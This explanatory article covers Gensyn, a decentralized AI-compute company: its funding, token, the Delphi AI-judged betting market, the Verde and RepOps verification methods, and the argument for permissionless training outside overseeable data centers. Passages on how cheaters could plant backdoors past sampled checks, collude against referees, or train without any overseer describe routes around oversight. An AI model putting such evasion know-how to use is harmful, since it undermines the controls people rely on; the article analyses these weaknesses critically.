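# Gensyn: decentralized machine-learning compute and the push for permissionless AI

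## The company, its funding and its products

Gensyn is a London company that builds a blockchain network on which strangers' computers can train and run AI models. Ben Fielding and Harry Grieve founded it in 2020, and its best-known backer is a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. People who work on AI oversight pay attention to Gensyn because the largest models are now trained in a small number of big data centers with known owners. A government can inspect those buildings or restrict the chips that go into them, but these controls would be much less effective if thousands of scattered machines could do the same work under no one's direction. Gensyn set out to build a market for that kind of work, though its main product today is a betting market in which an AI model decides who won.

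### Training on other people's machines

The AI models discussed here are very long lists of numbers, called parameters. Training usually starts from random values. The computer runs examples through the model, measures how wrong the output is, works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, moves them all slightly, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The computing power this takes is called compute, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single step of arithmetic.

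One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers split the work among thousands of chips, which have to keep combining their results. For a model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, one full set of adjustments comes to 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A 400-gigabit link inside a data center moves that in about a third of a second, while a home connection that uploads at 100 megabits per second needs 21 minutes. Researchers have found ways to send less data and to send it less often, but this gap is one reason training normally happens in one building. The other reason is trust, because a company that owns all its chips doesn't have to worry about strangers returning made-up results to collect a fee.

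Distributed training means training one model across several distant sites under a single organization's control, as when a company links three of its own data centers. Decentralized training uses machines that belong to many independent parties, ideally with no central coordinator. Gensyn aims for decentralized training on a permissionless network, which is open to anyone who follows its protocol, the shared rules and software by which the machines exchange work, checks and payment. Unlike an ordinary cloud provider, such a network has no one who can refuse users or close their accounts.

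Gensyn uses a blockchain for the bookkeeping that a company would otherwise do. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single one can rewrite it. Gensyn's *Overview* of its trial network lists uses that include giving each participant a lasting identity, making payments and verifying operations performed by untrusted machines. The training itself happens off the ledger. Gensyn's chain is a rollup, meaning that it processes transactions itself and relies on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, for security. The network also has a token, a tradable unit used for payments and deposits. A machine's owner who has put down a deposit can lose it if caught cheating. To detect cheating, Gensyn uses a checking method named Verde and software that makes a computation give identical results on different hardware.

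### Founders and funding

Fielding wrote a PhD on neural architecture search, the use of algorithms to design the structure of neural networks. Grieve came from applied machine learning and economics. They met at Entrepreneur First, a program where people who want to start a company can find a co-founder. Earlier work on data privacy led them to work on compute. The two are connected because a model that learns from private data without anyone collecting it has to train on other people's machines, where the data is already stored.

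Fielding is now chief executive, but Grieve's current position is less clear. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that lists the token, names Grieve as co-founder in its profile of the project. Gensyn's press release for the April product launch quotes only Fielding and does not mention Grieve (Gensyn, 2026).

The company has raised money in four venture rounds, and a sister body, the Gensyn Foundation, has held one public sale of tokens.

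| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Pre-seed | $1.1 million | 7percent Ventures took part |
| March 2022 | Seed | $6.5 million | CoinFund |
| June 2023 | Series A | $43 million | a16z crypto |
| October 2025 | Venture round | $16.7 million | a16z crypto |
| December 2025 | Public token sale | $11.7 million after refunds | None |

Details of the first three rounds come from Binance's profile, and those of the last two come from The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026), which is also the best single account of the company's finances. The rows add up to $79 million, of which $67.3 million is venture money. The Block gives the total as over $78 million. Binance gives it as over $80 million, which is consistent with counting the $16.14 million that bidders committed in the token sale before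 refunds.

The October 2025 round valued the network at $1 billion fully diluted, which is the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens that will ever exist. Gensyn fixed its supply at 10 billion, so the valuation works out to ten cents a token. It does not mean that anyone had paid, or could have got, $1 billion. When trading began, only about 1.3 billion tokens, 13 percent of the supply, were in circulation.

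The December sale capped the token price at the same ten cents. Gensyn (2025) offered 300 million tokens, 3 percent of the supply, in an auction that accepted bids at fully diluted values from $1 million to $1 billion. Selling every token at the ceiling would have raised $30 million, and bidders committed a little over half of that. The foundation also set aside 2 percent of the supply as a bonus for people who had taken part in the trial network. They received the bonus as extra tokens on top of a purchase, so participants who didn't buy in the sale received no bonus, even if they had lent a computer for months.

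Gensyn sold its token under the name AI, and it trades as AIGENSYN. Trading started on April 29, 2026, and the price reached $0.1035 that day, according to CoinMarketCap's *Gensyn price*, just above the price implied by a16z crypto's round. Within two weeks it had fallen by two thirds. In late November 2026, CoinGecko's *Gensyn AI Price* listed it at about 1.6 cents, 85 percent below its peak. That price gave a fully diluted value of $164 million, roughly a sixth of the October 2025 figure. The tokens in circulation were worth $21.4 million, about half of what the company had raised in its Series A alone. The token's price is poor evidence of whether the technology works, but it affects how much the network can pay and how much a deposit in tokens puts at risk.

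### Delphi

Gensyn launched Delphi, its first main product, on April 22, 2026. Users bet on the answer to a question, and an AI model later reads the evidence and decides which answer was correct. Gensyn insists on calling Delphi an "information market", though its own documentation uses "prediction market", the usual term for sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade on elections, sports and other events. Gensyn bases the distinction on the fact that Delphi's users write the questions, whereas those companies choose which questions to list and how to resolve them. Fielding told The Block that Gensyn was aiming for niche markets that the big platforms would never build.

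In a thinly traded market, there may be nobody to take the other side of a bet. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that the company turned to the pari-mutuel pool, an old racetrack method, to address this. Suppose people have put $600 on "yes" and $400 on "no", and the answer is yes. The winners share the $1,000, so each winning dollar gets back about $1.67 before fees, and the pool can never owe more than it holds. However, nobody knows the final odds until betting closes. Delphi's version sells shares in each outcome at a price that rises continuously as demand for that outcome grows. Early buyers therefore know what they are paying, though not exactly what a winning share will return. The person who creates the market puts in some money to start the pool and can lose only part of that deposit.

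The creator also picks the AI model that will judge and writes its instructions, starting from a template. The two main options are a commercial-style "foundation model" from a list selected by Gensyn, which is fast, and an open-source model inside Gensyn's reproducible software, which is slower but produces a receipt that anyone can use to rerun the judgment and check the answer. A third option is the same as the second but run by an outside infrastructure provider. Fielding told The Block that anyone can rerun and verify the settlement, but by Gensyn's own engineering account, this applies to the markets that use the reproducible software. The same account calls the fast option good enough for the long tail of small questions, which are the markets Delphi is meant to serve.

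Even a perfect receipt proves only that a given model gave a given answer to a given prompt, not that the answer was right or the prompt fair. In *How the Creator Economy and AI Could Reshape Prediction Markets*, Mavrou objected that AI judges move the governance problem into the choice of model and evidence rather than removing it. A market's creator can phrase the question, choose the judge and write its instructions, while also holding shares in the outcome and earning a fee on every trade. Gensyn claims that a bad ruling can be traced to a specific prompt, model and run, not that its judges are infallible. This is a real improvement on an unexplained decision by an operator, but it does little for someone who has already lost a bet because of a bad ruling.

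A market's creator earns 1.5 percent of all the money traded if the market settles successfully, and the protocol takes 0.5 percent. Gensyn uses the protocol's share to buy its own token and destroys a portion of what it buys, which is meant to support the price. The protocol's 0.5 percent fee is hard to reconcile with the launch press release, which promised markets "without platform gatekeepers taking a cut".

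Delphi was also not permissionless at the start, in the sense defined above. Anyone could trade, but only invited users could open a market, and others joined a waiting list. Fielding said that the list would grow until the platform was fully open. Gensyn now says in its documentation that anyone can create a market on any topic, but it also said "anyone" in its April launch post, which linked to the waiting list, so the wording alone does not prove that users no longer need an invitation. Gensyn also filters which questions appear in its app, but it cannot alter a live market, because each one runs as its own program on the blockchain with no provision for changes.

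### When the main network opened, and how much people use it

Blockchain projects usually run a testnet, a trial network whose tokens are worth nothing, before opening a mainnet, where the money is real. Gensyn launched its testnet in March 2025, and Delphi ran on it from December. Sources disagree about when the mainnet opened. Binance gives April 22, 2026, the day of the Delphi launch, but The Block reported that same day that, according to Fielding, the mainnet was still some weeks away.

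Gensyn's own pages partly support Fielding's version. The company's launch post of April 22 mentioned only test volume, not a mainnet. On May 7, *Building Delphi* said that Delphi "is live on Gensyn Mainnet", so real-money trading opened between those dates. The chain was probably running by April 29, since the token is on it and began trading then. Binance seems to have merged the product launch and the network launch into one date.

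It is hard to tell how much people have used Delphi since its mainnet launch, because neither Gensyn's launch material nor its current documentation gives a mainnet volume, though the company has published trading rules, research and software for Delphi since May. The figures in circulation are from the testnet, where one sports market had more than 87,000 traders and $4.88 million in volume, according to Binance's profile. Those traders were betting tokens without value, and some may have been hoping for the bonus in the token sale, so the figures are weak evidence of what they would do with their own money. The volume was also small compared with Polymarket and Kalshi, which each handle billions of dollars a month. If all of it had been in real money, the protocol's 0.5 percent share would have come to $24,400.

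### Whether anyone can buy training

Gensyn's network has no operating paid market for training, although the company originally planned one. Its founding technical paper described a "hyperscale, cost-efficient compute protocol" for deep learning, and Gensyn now files that paper under "legacy" in its documentation.

The testnet's main application, RL Swarm, let volunteers' machines work together to improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and adjusts according to how well it scores. This was post-training, which means further training of a model that somebody else had already trained at much greater expense. Two smaller applications, BlockAssist and CodeAssist, trained models on how a person played Minecraft or wrote code. Gensyn has paused RL Swarm, along with every node that it hosted, and tells developers that "No official swarms are running at this time".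 It has ended the other two applications to concentrate on Delphi. The tools it still maintains are for running finished models reproducibly, passing messages between AI agents, and trading on Delphi.

Gensyn comes closest to selling compute by letting Delphi creators have an outside provider run the judging model. In May this option was available only for partner markets. It involves inference, or running an existing model, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training does. Fielding has presented Delphi as a route back to the first plan, with models one day training on the network's machines and covering their costs by trading on what they have learned. No such system is running yet.

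Gensyn has also changed how it describes itself. In April 2026 it called itself "the network for machine intelligence". Its current home page, *machines that predict the future*, describes it as a machine learning research and production lab whose mission is the page's title. In September it hired two specialists in prediction markets, Rafael Frongillo as head of research and Bo Waggoner as a researcher.

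Gensyn still trains models, though. Its *News* announces open-1b, a model whose training outsiders can audit, and a successor, open-8b, which is still in training and which the company intends for practical use. Gensyn chose to make these models, and outsiders still cannot post their own training jobs on the network and pay strangers to run them.

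## How the network checks work done by untrusted machines

When a buyer pays a stranger to train a model, testing the result may not reveal whether the stranger stopped early or slipped in poisoned data. Rerunning the whole job would reveal this, but a buyer with the hardware to do that had little reason to hire anyone. Hiring a second stranger to rerun it doubles the bill, and that stranger's work may need checking too. Spot checks are also difficult because each training step starts from the result of the one before, so checking step 5,000 requires the parameters as they stood after step 4,999.

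### The 2022 design

Gensyn's *Litepaper* (2022) set out a market with four roles. Submitters post jobs and pay for them, solvers do the training, verifiers check the solvers, and whistleblowers check the verifiers.

While training, the solver saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at regular intervals, and records which training examples it used in between. Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of record in 2021 and named it proof-of-learning. A verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and measures how far its parameters are from the solver's. Even honest runs can differ slightly, so verifiers first rerun parts of the job with different random seeds to see how much difference to expect. The protocol accepts any result within that distance.

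A whistleblower who thinks a verifier got it wrong can issue a challenge. The two sides narrow their disagreement down to one basic operation, and the blockchain performs that operation to decide who was right. A successful whistleblower can collect a reward from the cheats' deposits. But if the risk of losing deposits keeps everyone honest, whistleblowers find nothing, earn nothing and stop checking, which makes cheating profitable again. Gensyn borrowed a fix for this "verifier's dilemma" from Truebit, an earlier blockchain project. The protocol forces an occasional error and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it.

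The litepaper's only test was a simulation in which Gensyn trained a small image classifier on one six-core processor. The checks added about 46 percent to the training time. The simulation involved no strangers or real deposits, so it did not test whether the incentives work.

A check that accepts approximate matches leaves room for cheating. In 2023, Fang and colleagues published practical attacks on proof-of-learning in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Gensyn now acknowledges in *Verde Verification System In Production* that cheats can spoof proof-of-learning and that the method misses small manipulations of the data, such as those that plant a backdoor (hidden behavior triggered by a chosen input). A notice at the top of the litepaper says it is out of date and lists a "more robust audit strategy" and a reproducible runtime among the changes, but doesn't give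 the attacks as the reason.

### How Verde settles a disagreement

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removed the tolerance. The team came from Gensyn, New York University and the research arm of a16z crypto, Gensyn's main investor. They built on refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary computer programs. Several untrusted machines do the same job, and a referee with limited computing power settles any disagreement by checking one small step. If two machines start from the same point and get different results, they must have diverged at some first step, and at least one of them got that step wrong.

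Verde finds this step by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Two trainers can therefore compare many gigabytes of parameters by sending the referee a few dozen characters each.

In a job of 10,000 training steps with 100 checkpoints per round, for example, both trainers save and hash a checkpoint every 100 steps. If their final results differ, each sends the referee its 100 hashes. Suppose the hashes match through step 3,700 and differ at step 3,800. Both trainers then reload their checkpoint from step 3,700 and rerun the next 100 steps, hashing after every one. The new hashes first differ at step 3,742. Finding that step took two rounds, and each trainer reran 1 percent of the job.

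With N checkpoints per round, the trainers rerun at most 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N−1) of the job, which is 5.3 percent for N = 20 and 1.01 percent for N = 100.

The trainers could avoid rerunning anything by hashing after every step, but hashing a model with eight billion parameters takes about 15 seconds on the laptop-class processor that Arun and colleagues used. Hashing after each of 10,000 steps would take nearly 42 hours, compared with 25 minutes for 100 checkpoints. Saving more checkpoints also takes more disk space. One hundred copies of such a model's parameters take up 3.2 terabytes at four bytes per parameter, and roughly three times that with the optimizer state, the running averages that many training methods need to resume.

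The referee now knows which step is in dispute, but a single step of a large model is still too much for a weak machine to rerun, so Verde repeats the search inside the step. A training step is a fixed sequence of operations, and most of the computation is matrix multiplication. Each trainer reruns the disputed step and hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee then looks for the first operation where the trainers' hashes differ. A trainer can't substitute different hashes at this stage, because the hash it gave earlier for the whole step was computed from the hashes of these operations.

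If the trainers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the model that the buyer specified. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to a value that both have already committed to. The referee has to compute something only when the trainers agree on the operation and its inputs but report different outputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If even that is too much, the referee can break a large operation into smaller pieces.

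### Making different chips agree

The scheme depends on bitwise reproducibility, which means that honest machines must produce exactly the same bits on different hardware. Their outputs normally differ, and without reproducibility the referee would rule against honest trainers.

Rounding can make different chips get different results from the same calculation. A common 32-bit number format keeps about seven significant digits. Suppose a chip using this format has to add 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1. If it adds the first two numbers first, it gets 0 and then 1. If it starts with the last two, the exact answer is −99,999,999, which has too many digits, so the chip rounds it to −100,000,000 and the total comes out as 0. Each entry in a large matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and a graphics chip (GPU) splits the sum among its many cores. Chips with different designs split it differently,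 so they add the terms in a different order.

Rounding differences cause problems outside Gensyn too. When they arise between the software that trains a model and the software that generates its text, they can change the probability of the next word and make training hard to debug. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) also solves this by making the two sides match bit for bit.

Gensyn's solution is RepOps (reproducible operators), which makes every chip add the terms of each entry in a matrix product in the same order. The entries don't depend on one another, so the chip can still compute them all in parallel. Gensyn's *Internals* describes the current version, which also replaces functions such as sines and exponentials, which chips calculate in slightly different ways. The 2025 version worked on only one GPU at a time. The current one can run models of up to 72 billion parameters split across several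 GPUs, and the output doesn't depend on how many pieces the model is in.

### What the checking costs

Forcing a fixed order leaves part of the chip idle. Arun and colleagues say in their introduction that this adds less than 30 percent to the time for large matrix multiplications, but in their benchmarks the extra time levels off at about 35 percent on one chip and 60 to 70 percent on another. They measured the following for whole models.

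| Model | GPU | Extra time to run | Extra time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |

The often-quoted figure of about 60 percent comes from the top row. The T4, the smaller and cheaper chip, does much worse on the same model, which is a problem for a network meant to use whatever hardware people already own. The comparison is also with ordinary 32-bit training, while developers now mostly train in faster 16-bit formats. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the technical report on the auditable model that Gensyn has since trained, puts the model's core matrix operations at several times slower than the standard 16-bit version.

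At least two trainers also have to do the job, which brings the total for the small Llama model to about 3.3 times the computing of one ordinary run on the A100 and about 9.5 times on the T4. Arun and colleagues compare this with cryptographic proofs, where the trainer produces a short mathematical proof that it ran the program correctly, so the buyer needs no second trainer. They estimate that this method takes at least 10,000 times the computing of the original job. Proving one training step of a 125-million-parameter model took about 15 minutes.

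Gensyn has since proposed a way to avoid running everything twice. One trainer does the whole job, the blockchain picks one interval between checkpoints at random, and a verifier reruns it. With 100 intervals, this adds about 1 percent to the computing instead of 100 percent. The protection then comes mainly from the trainer's deposit. A trainer who skips a tenth of the work has a one-in-ten chance of losing the deposit, so a deposit as large as the price of the job is enough to make skipping work unprofitable. But someone planting a backdoor may need to corrupt only one interval, and would go undetected 99 times out of 100. To deter that person, the deposit would have to be about 99 times what the backdoor is worth to them, which there is no way for a protocol to determine.

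### Cheaper proofs of training

Recent research has lowered the estimated cost of cryptographic proofs of training. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) estimates that a very large training run could be made provable by adding 2 to 10 percent to the trainer's costs. An earlier estimate was 500,000 times the cost of training. In the paper's design, the trainer publishes hashes of its intermediate results while an auditor's devices record the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the trainer proves only those, without revealing the model.

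Nobody has built this system. Its designers expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The system is designed for a single data center where an auditor can attach equipment, so it would suit a regulator better than a network of strangers. Most of the estimated overhead, which excludes generating the proofs, comes from making the computation repeatable, which added 1.6 to 8.2 percent in their tests. That is far less than the overhead of RepOps, largely because the tests used identical chips.

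*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a working system that adds a compact fingerprint of the parameters to a signed record after every update and replays some of the updates at random. With a single trainer and a model of two billion parameters, this took at most 1.19 times as long as normal training. The guarantee is weaker than Verde's because the system catches cheating only with some probability. The fast version also relies on a scrambled program that the trainer supposedly can't forge or alter, but it runs on the trainer's own machine, and a determined attacker with full control of that machine has a strong incentive to try.

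Other groups have worked on separate parts of the problem. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which presents a method for auditing outsourced fine-tuning by replaying selected stretches, describes several of them. AFTUNE combines sampled reruns with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip designed so that even the machine's owner can't tamper with them. Gensyn rejects such hardware because researchers have found security holes in early versions and most GPUs lack it. Hawkeye exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. This could threaten RepOps, since a checker that can imitate the original chip doesn't need the trainer to slow down. For running finished models, *EigenAI* (2026) offers much the same features as Gensyn, including repeatable output, receipts and a way to challenge a result.

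Verde still makes sense when the machines are all different and the buyer wants more than a good chance of catching a cheat. Its price advantage now looks much smaller than the 2025 comparison suggested.

### Collusion and the missing referee

Verde guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest. If two trainers return the same false result, the referee never gets involved because there is no disagreement to settle. If all the trainers are dishonest but return different results, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining one's wrong result.

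On a permissionless network, one person can register many machines under different names. If someone secretly controls a fifth of the machines and the protocol assigns two at random to each job, that person will control both trainers in 4 percent of jobs. Adding a third trainer cuts this to 0.8 percent but raises the buyer's cost by half. Arun and colleagues accept that the method needs a large pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented from the same data center. They also leave open how to pay people for checking, a problem the litepaper's jackpots were meant to solve.

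Someone also has to act as referee. The buyer can do it, but then the trainer has to trust the buyer to rule fairly before paying. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, would be neutral. However, Ethereum's virtual machine doesn't support floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks use, and Arun and colleagues left an Ethereum referee to future work. In *Verde*, the blog post that announced the method, Gensyn said the referee could be "a smart contract or a jury of verifiers".

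Gensyn's later accounts of Verde describe no such referee in operation. Its *Introducing Judge* presents a system for grading AI answers that has Verde at its core and the client as referee. The company says Verde is in use there but does not report any real dispute that Verde has settled. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026), a poster on the work, won the best poster award at a leading security conference in May 2026, which suggests that other researchers find the idea interesting.

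The training run behind *OPEN-1B* is the most complete test of whether the work can be reproduced. Gensyn published the training data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, which is more than almost any other developer offers. Anyone can rerun any step on an ordinary processor, an Apple machine or a consumer GPU. But Gensyn ran the training itself, so the project didn't test whether strangers with money at stake would do the work honestly.

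Outsiders can currently use one part of this system, the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), which packages RepOps for running finished models but not for training. Each run produces a receipt containing hashes of the model, the prompt, the settings and the output. Gensyn's *Receipts* distinguishes between validating a receipt, which only checks that its hashes are consistent, and verifying it, which means running the model again and comparing the output. Verification repeats the full run, without Verde's search for a disputed operation, but the computation is manageable for a single prompt.

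Receipts from older versions of the software may fail on the current one, so a checker may have to find the version that made them. According to Gensyn's *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*, parts of the software are also proprietary and come from Gensyn's servers. Someone who verifies a receipt with REE is trusting the same closed code that produced it, and a flaw in that code could appear identically in both runs.

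### When the model is wrong

Gensyn's essay *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* discusses how betting markets get manipulated. It describes a market on the temperature in Paris that paid out in April 2026 based on one airport sensor, whose reading contradicted every other weather source in the city. One trader won more than $21,000, and the authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer.

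The same question could be asked on Delphi, with an REE model as the judge. These models have no internet access. Under the trial network's rules in Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, the market's creator fetches the weather page, adds it to the prompt, runs the model, pastes in the receipt and selects the outcome that the model's answer points to. If the page shows the false reading, the model answers "yes". The receipt is valid but the answer is wrong, and a trader who bet on "no" would get exactly the same answer by rerunning the model on a different GPU. A rerun would also repeat the mistake if the sensor had been fine and the model had misread the page. Verde wouldn't help, because two honest machines would agree and there would be no dispute to settle.

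Gensyn's *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, acknowledges that "a receipt is not a lie detector". The rerun does rule out one kind of fraud, in which the creator makes up the model's answer.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) shows that two competing parties, one of them honest, can convince a weak referee of which of two models is more accurate. The referee still has to look up the true answer, but only once. For the Paris market, it would need a reading from a thermometer the creator didn't choose.

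In the oracle essay, Gensyn proposes letting token holders overturn the AI's ruling, but only by a large majority. Let ε be the share of questions that the AI gets wrong and α the share of votes needed to overturn it. An attacker needs α of the votes to reverse a correct ruling, but only about 1 − α to protect a wrong one, since that is enough to stop the others reaching α. Gensyn weights the two risks by how often the AI is right or wrong, which gives (1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα, and finds that the larger of them is smallest when α = 1 − ε. For an AI that errs 5 percent of the time, the best threshold is therefore 95 percent.

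This makes correct rulings very hard to overturn, but anyone with slightly more than 5 percent of the votes could block the correction of a wrong one. The calculation also assumes that bettors can't influence the AI's answer, which is false if a Delphi creator with a stake in the outcome supplies the evidence to an REE judge. Gensyn warns that language models tend to make mistakes in patterns an attacker can learn, and suggests auditing a model on past questions before trusting it as a judge.

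## The argument for permissionless AI, premise by premise

Fielding traces Gensyn to a noisy computer full of early GPUs that he built and crammed under his desk when he started his PhD at Northumbria University in 2015. He wanted to study how groups of models could learn from one another, but Google was working on the same idea with thousands of GPUs. In Wilser's *Ben Fielding* (2025), an interview for the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk, Fielding argues that scarce computing resources give centralized AI companies a "huge moat" and that people "should have the right to build machine learning technologies".

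Grieve puts more weight on prices. *Gensyn raises £33.8m in a16z crypto-led round*, a June 2023 UKTN article, quotes him as saying "We believe in computational liberty" and complaining that "cloud oligopolists" have sought rent on hardware for over a decade. In the same article, Fielding says the best way to reduce bias and misalignment is to let more people build models that reflect their views. The founders discuss censorship resistance in *Building Gensyn*, a talk on the website of their investor a16z crypto. Gensyn states the case most fully in *GPT@home*, an essay from about 2024.

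These sources contain little about regulation. The essay warns that paying contributors in tokens can cause regulatory trouble if a network isn't decentralized enough, but this concerns the payment scheme rather than dangerous models. The 2022 litepaper promised a protocol with "no administrative overseer or legal enforcement". Neither document proposes a limit on what people may train, and the essay counts the freedom to "train whatever models they prefer" as a benefit.

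Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Compute costs so much that only a few companies can train the most capable models.
2. This harms everyone else, who may pay too much or be refused service and who have no say in what the models value.
3. Machines belonging to many different people can together train models that matter.
4. The right way to bring those machines together is a neutral protocol that nobody controls.

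### The cost of compute

Gensyn's essay reports that OpenAI spent over $3 billion on training in a single year and that Anthropic expected individual runs to cost $10 billion from 2025. Based on past growth in training compute, it projects that runs in 2030 will use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would need roughly 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Fortune (2025) found the same worry among cryptocurrency founders generally and named Gensyn as one of the companies trying to address it.

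Chips are getting cheaper, and Gensyn expected the price of a given amount of computing to fall by 80 to 90 percent by 2030. It argues that the leading labs will use the savings to train even larger models. That is a good argument for anyone who wants to compete at the frontier, but a developer who only needs to match an older model still benefits from falling prices.

Compute is also only one of the barriers. The litepaper listed access to data and to human knowledge, such as correctly labeled examples, as separate problems, and Gensyn claimed to solve only the compute problem. Even if a network made computing cheap, the big labs would still have their private data and experienced staff.

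### Open weights and open training

The litepaper's example of harm was DALL-E, an image generator that OpenAI had trained at its own expense and declined to release. Since 2022, capable open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have become available for developers to download and run without asking anyone. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, estimates that roughly 80 percent of US AI startups build on China's open-source models. Brukhman runs CoinFund, which led Gensyn's seed round, and uses the figure to argue for decentralized training. But if the figure is even close to right, it weakens the case that a few companies can set prices or shut people out. Gensyn relied on these models too, since its volunteers mostly trained versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

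The founders' side can reply that an open-weight model exists only because a company chose to release it. People who download one can run it and train it further, but they had no say in the original training data and can't make the company release a successor. Brukhman argues that the economics of China's open models are shaky. But a company can't recall copies that people already have, so the danger is that open models will fall behind rather than disappear.

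Open training doesn't guarantee open weights either. Someone who pays a permissionless network to train a model could keep the result private.

Fielding's claim about bias and misalignment combines two problems. Having more developers could well produce models with a wider range of views. Misalignment usually means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, which can happen whatever the developers' views. Developers don't learn how to prevent it just because more people can build models.

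### Training over slow connections

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years if machines on home connections uploaded at 60 megabits per second and exchanged full updates after every step.

DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023, reduces how often the machines have to communicate. Every machine starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own share of the data, for up to 500 steps. It then works out how far its parameters have moved. The machines average these changes, apply the average to the shared copy and start again from there. If θ is the shared set of parameters and θ₁ to θ_R are the versions on R machines after training alone, the new shared version is

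θ − α × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_R)] / R

where α controls how much of the average change to apply. When α is 1, the result is simply the average of all the machines' models. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to ten, and compressing the updates can cut it further.

The machines' copies of the model diverge while they train separately, so the averaged model learns less from the same amount of computing. Going from one machine to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by about 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates this to a factor of about 6 for 10,000 machines, which is the result if each eightfold increase divides the effective compute by another 1.5. It calls the estimate naive, and results from eight machines are weak evidence about 10,000.

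### The largest runs so far

Covenant AI used a compressed relative of DiLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model on a network that anyone could join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. Each participant then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 weight changes, rounded to two bits each, and carried the rest over to its next update. Exchanging updates took 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time.

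A validator, the program that chose which updates to include, tested whether each update reduced the model's error on small samples of text. It gave a participant a negative score if their update helped more with random text than with the text assigned to them, because they had probably copied someone else's work. These tests need much less computing than Verde's exact checks, but they show only that an update seems useful, not that the participant did the work correctly.

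The finished Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, roughly matching Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a conventional model from 2023 that scored 65.6 percent. Lidin and colleagues also tested Consilience, an earlier decentralized model from Nous Research, which scored 24.2 percent, about the same as guessing among four answers. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents that run as proof that training over the internet works at scale, and promises to focus on performance next.

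The table compares four training runs. The compute figures use a common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved only |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved only |
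| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs |
| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Home GPUs and rented machines |

Few people have eight Nvidia B200 data center chips. In its post *Orion-100B*, rival developer Macrocosmos puts the cost at about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day, and objects that almost no one can join on those terms. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 per round.

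Pluralis-13B comes closer to the founders' picture. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes a system in which each machine holds only a few layers of the model, so a home GPU can help train a model too big for its memory. But the company calls the September 2026 run a systems test, and the run used about 1 percent as much compute as Covenant-72B.

Macrocosmos has since trained a model with 100 billion parameters, and TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls this the largest decentralized run ever announced. The run used 48 A100 GPUs in five US data centers and reached about 65 percent of centralized training speed. Even at full theoretical speed, 48 A100s would need about a year to match the arithmetic that went into Covenant-72B, so the record is probably for model size rather than amount of training.

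### How far this could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B finished later, but its total compute is within the range Epoch AI gave for those runs. The compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while compute for frontier models had recently grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, decentralized training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

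Epoch AI doubts that such networks can gather enough machines. It compares them with Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, Folding@home performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which over 100 days would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training of GPT-4. Epoch AI also compares them with Bitcoin, whose network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy a data center that could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for the frontier as of 2025.

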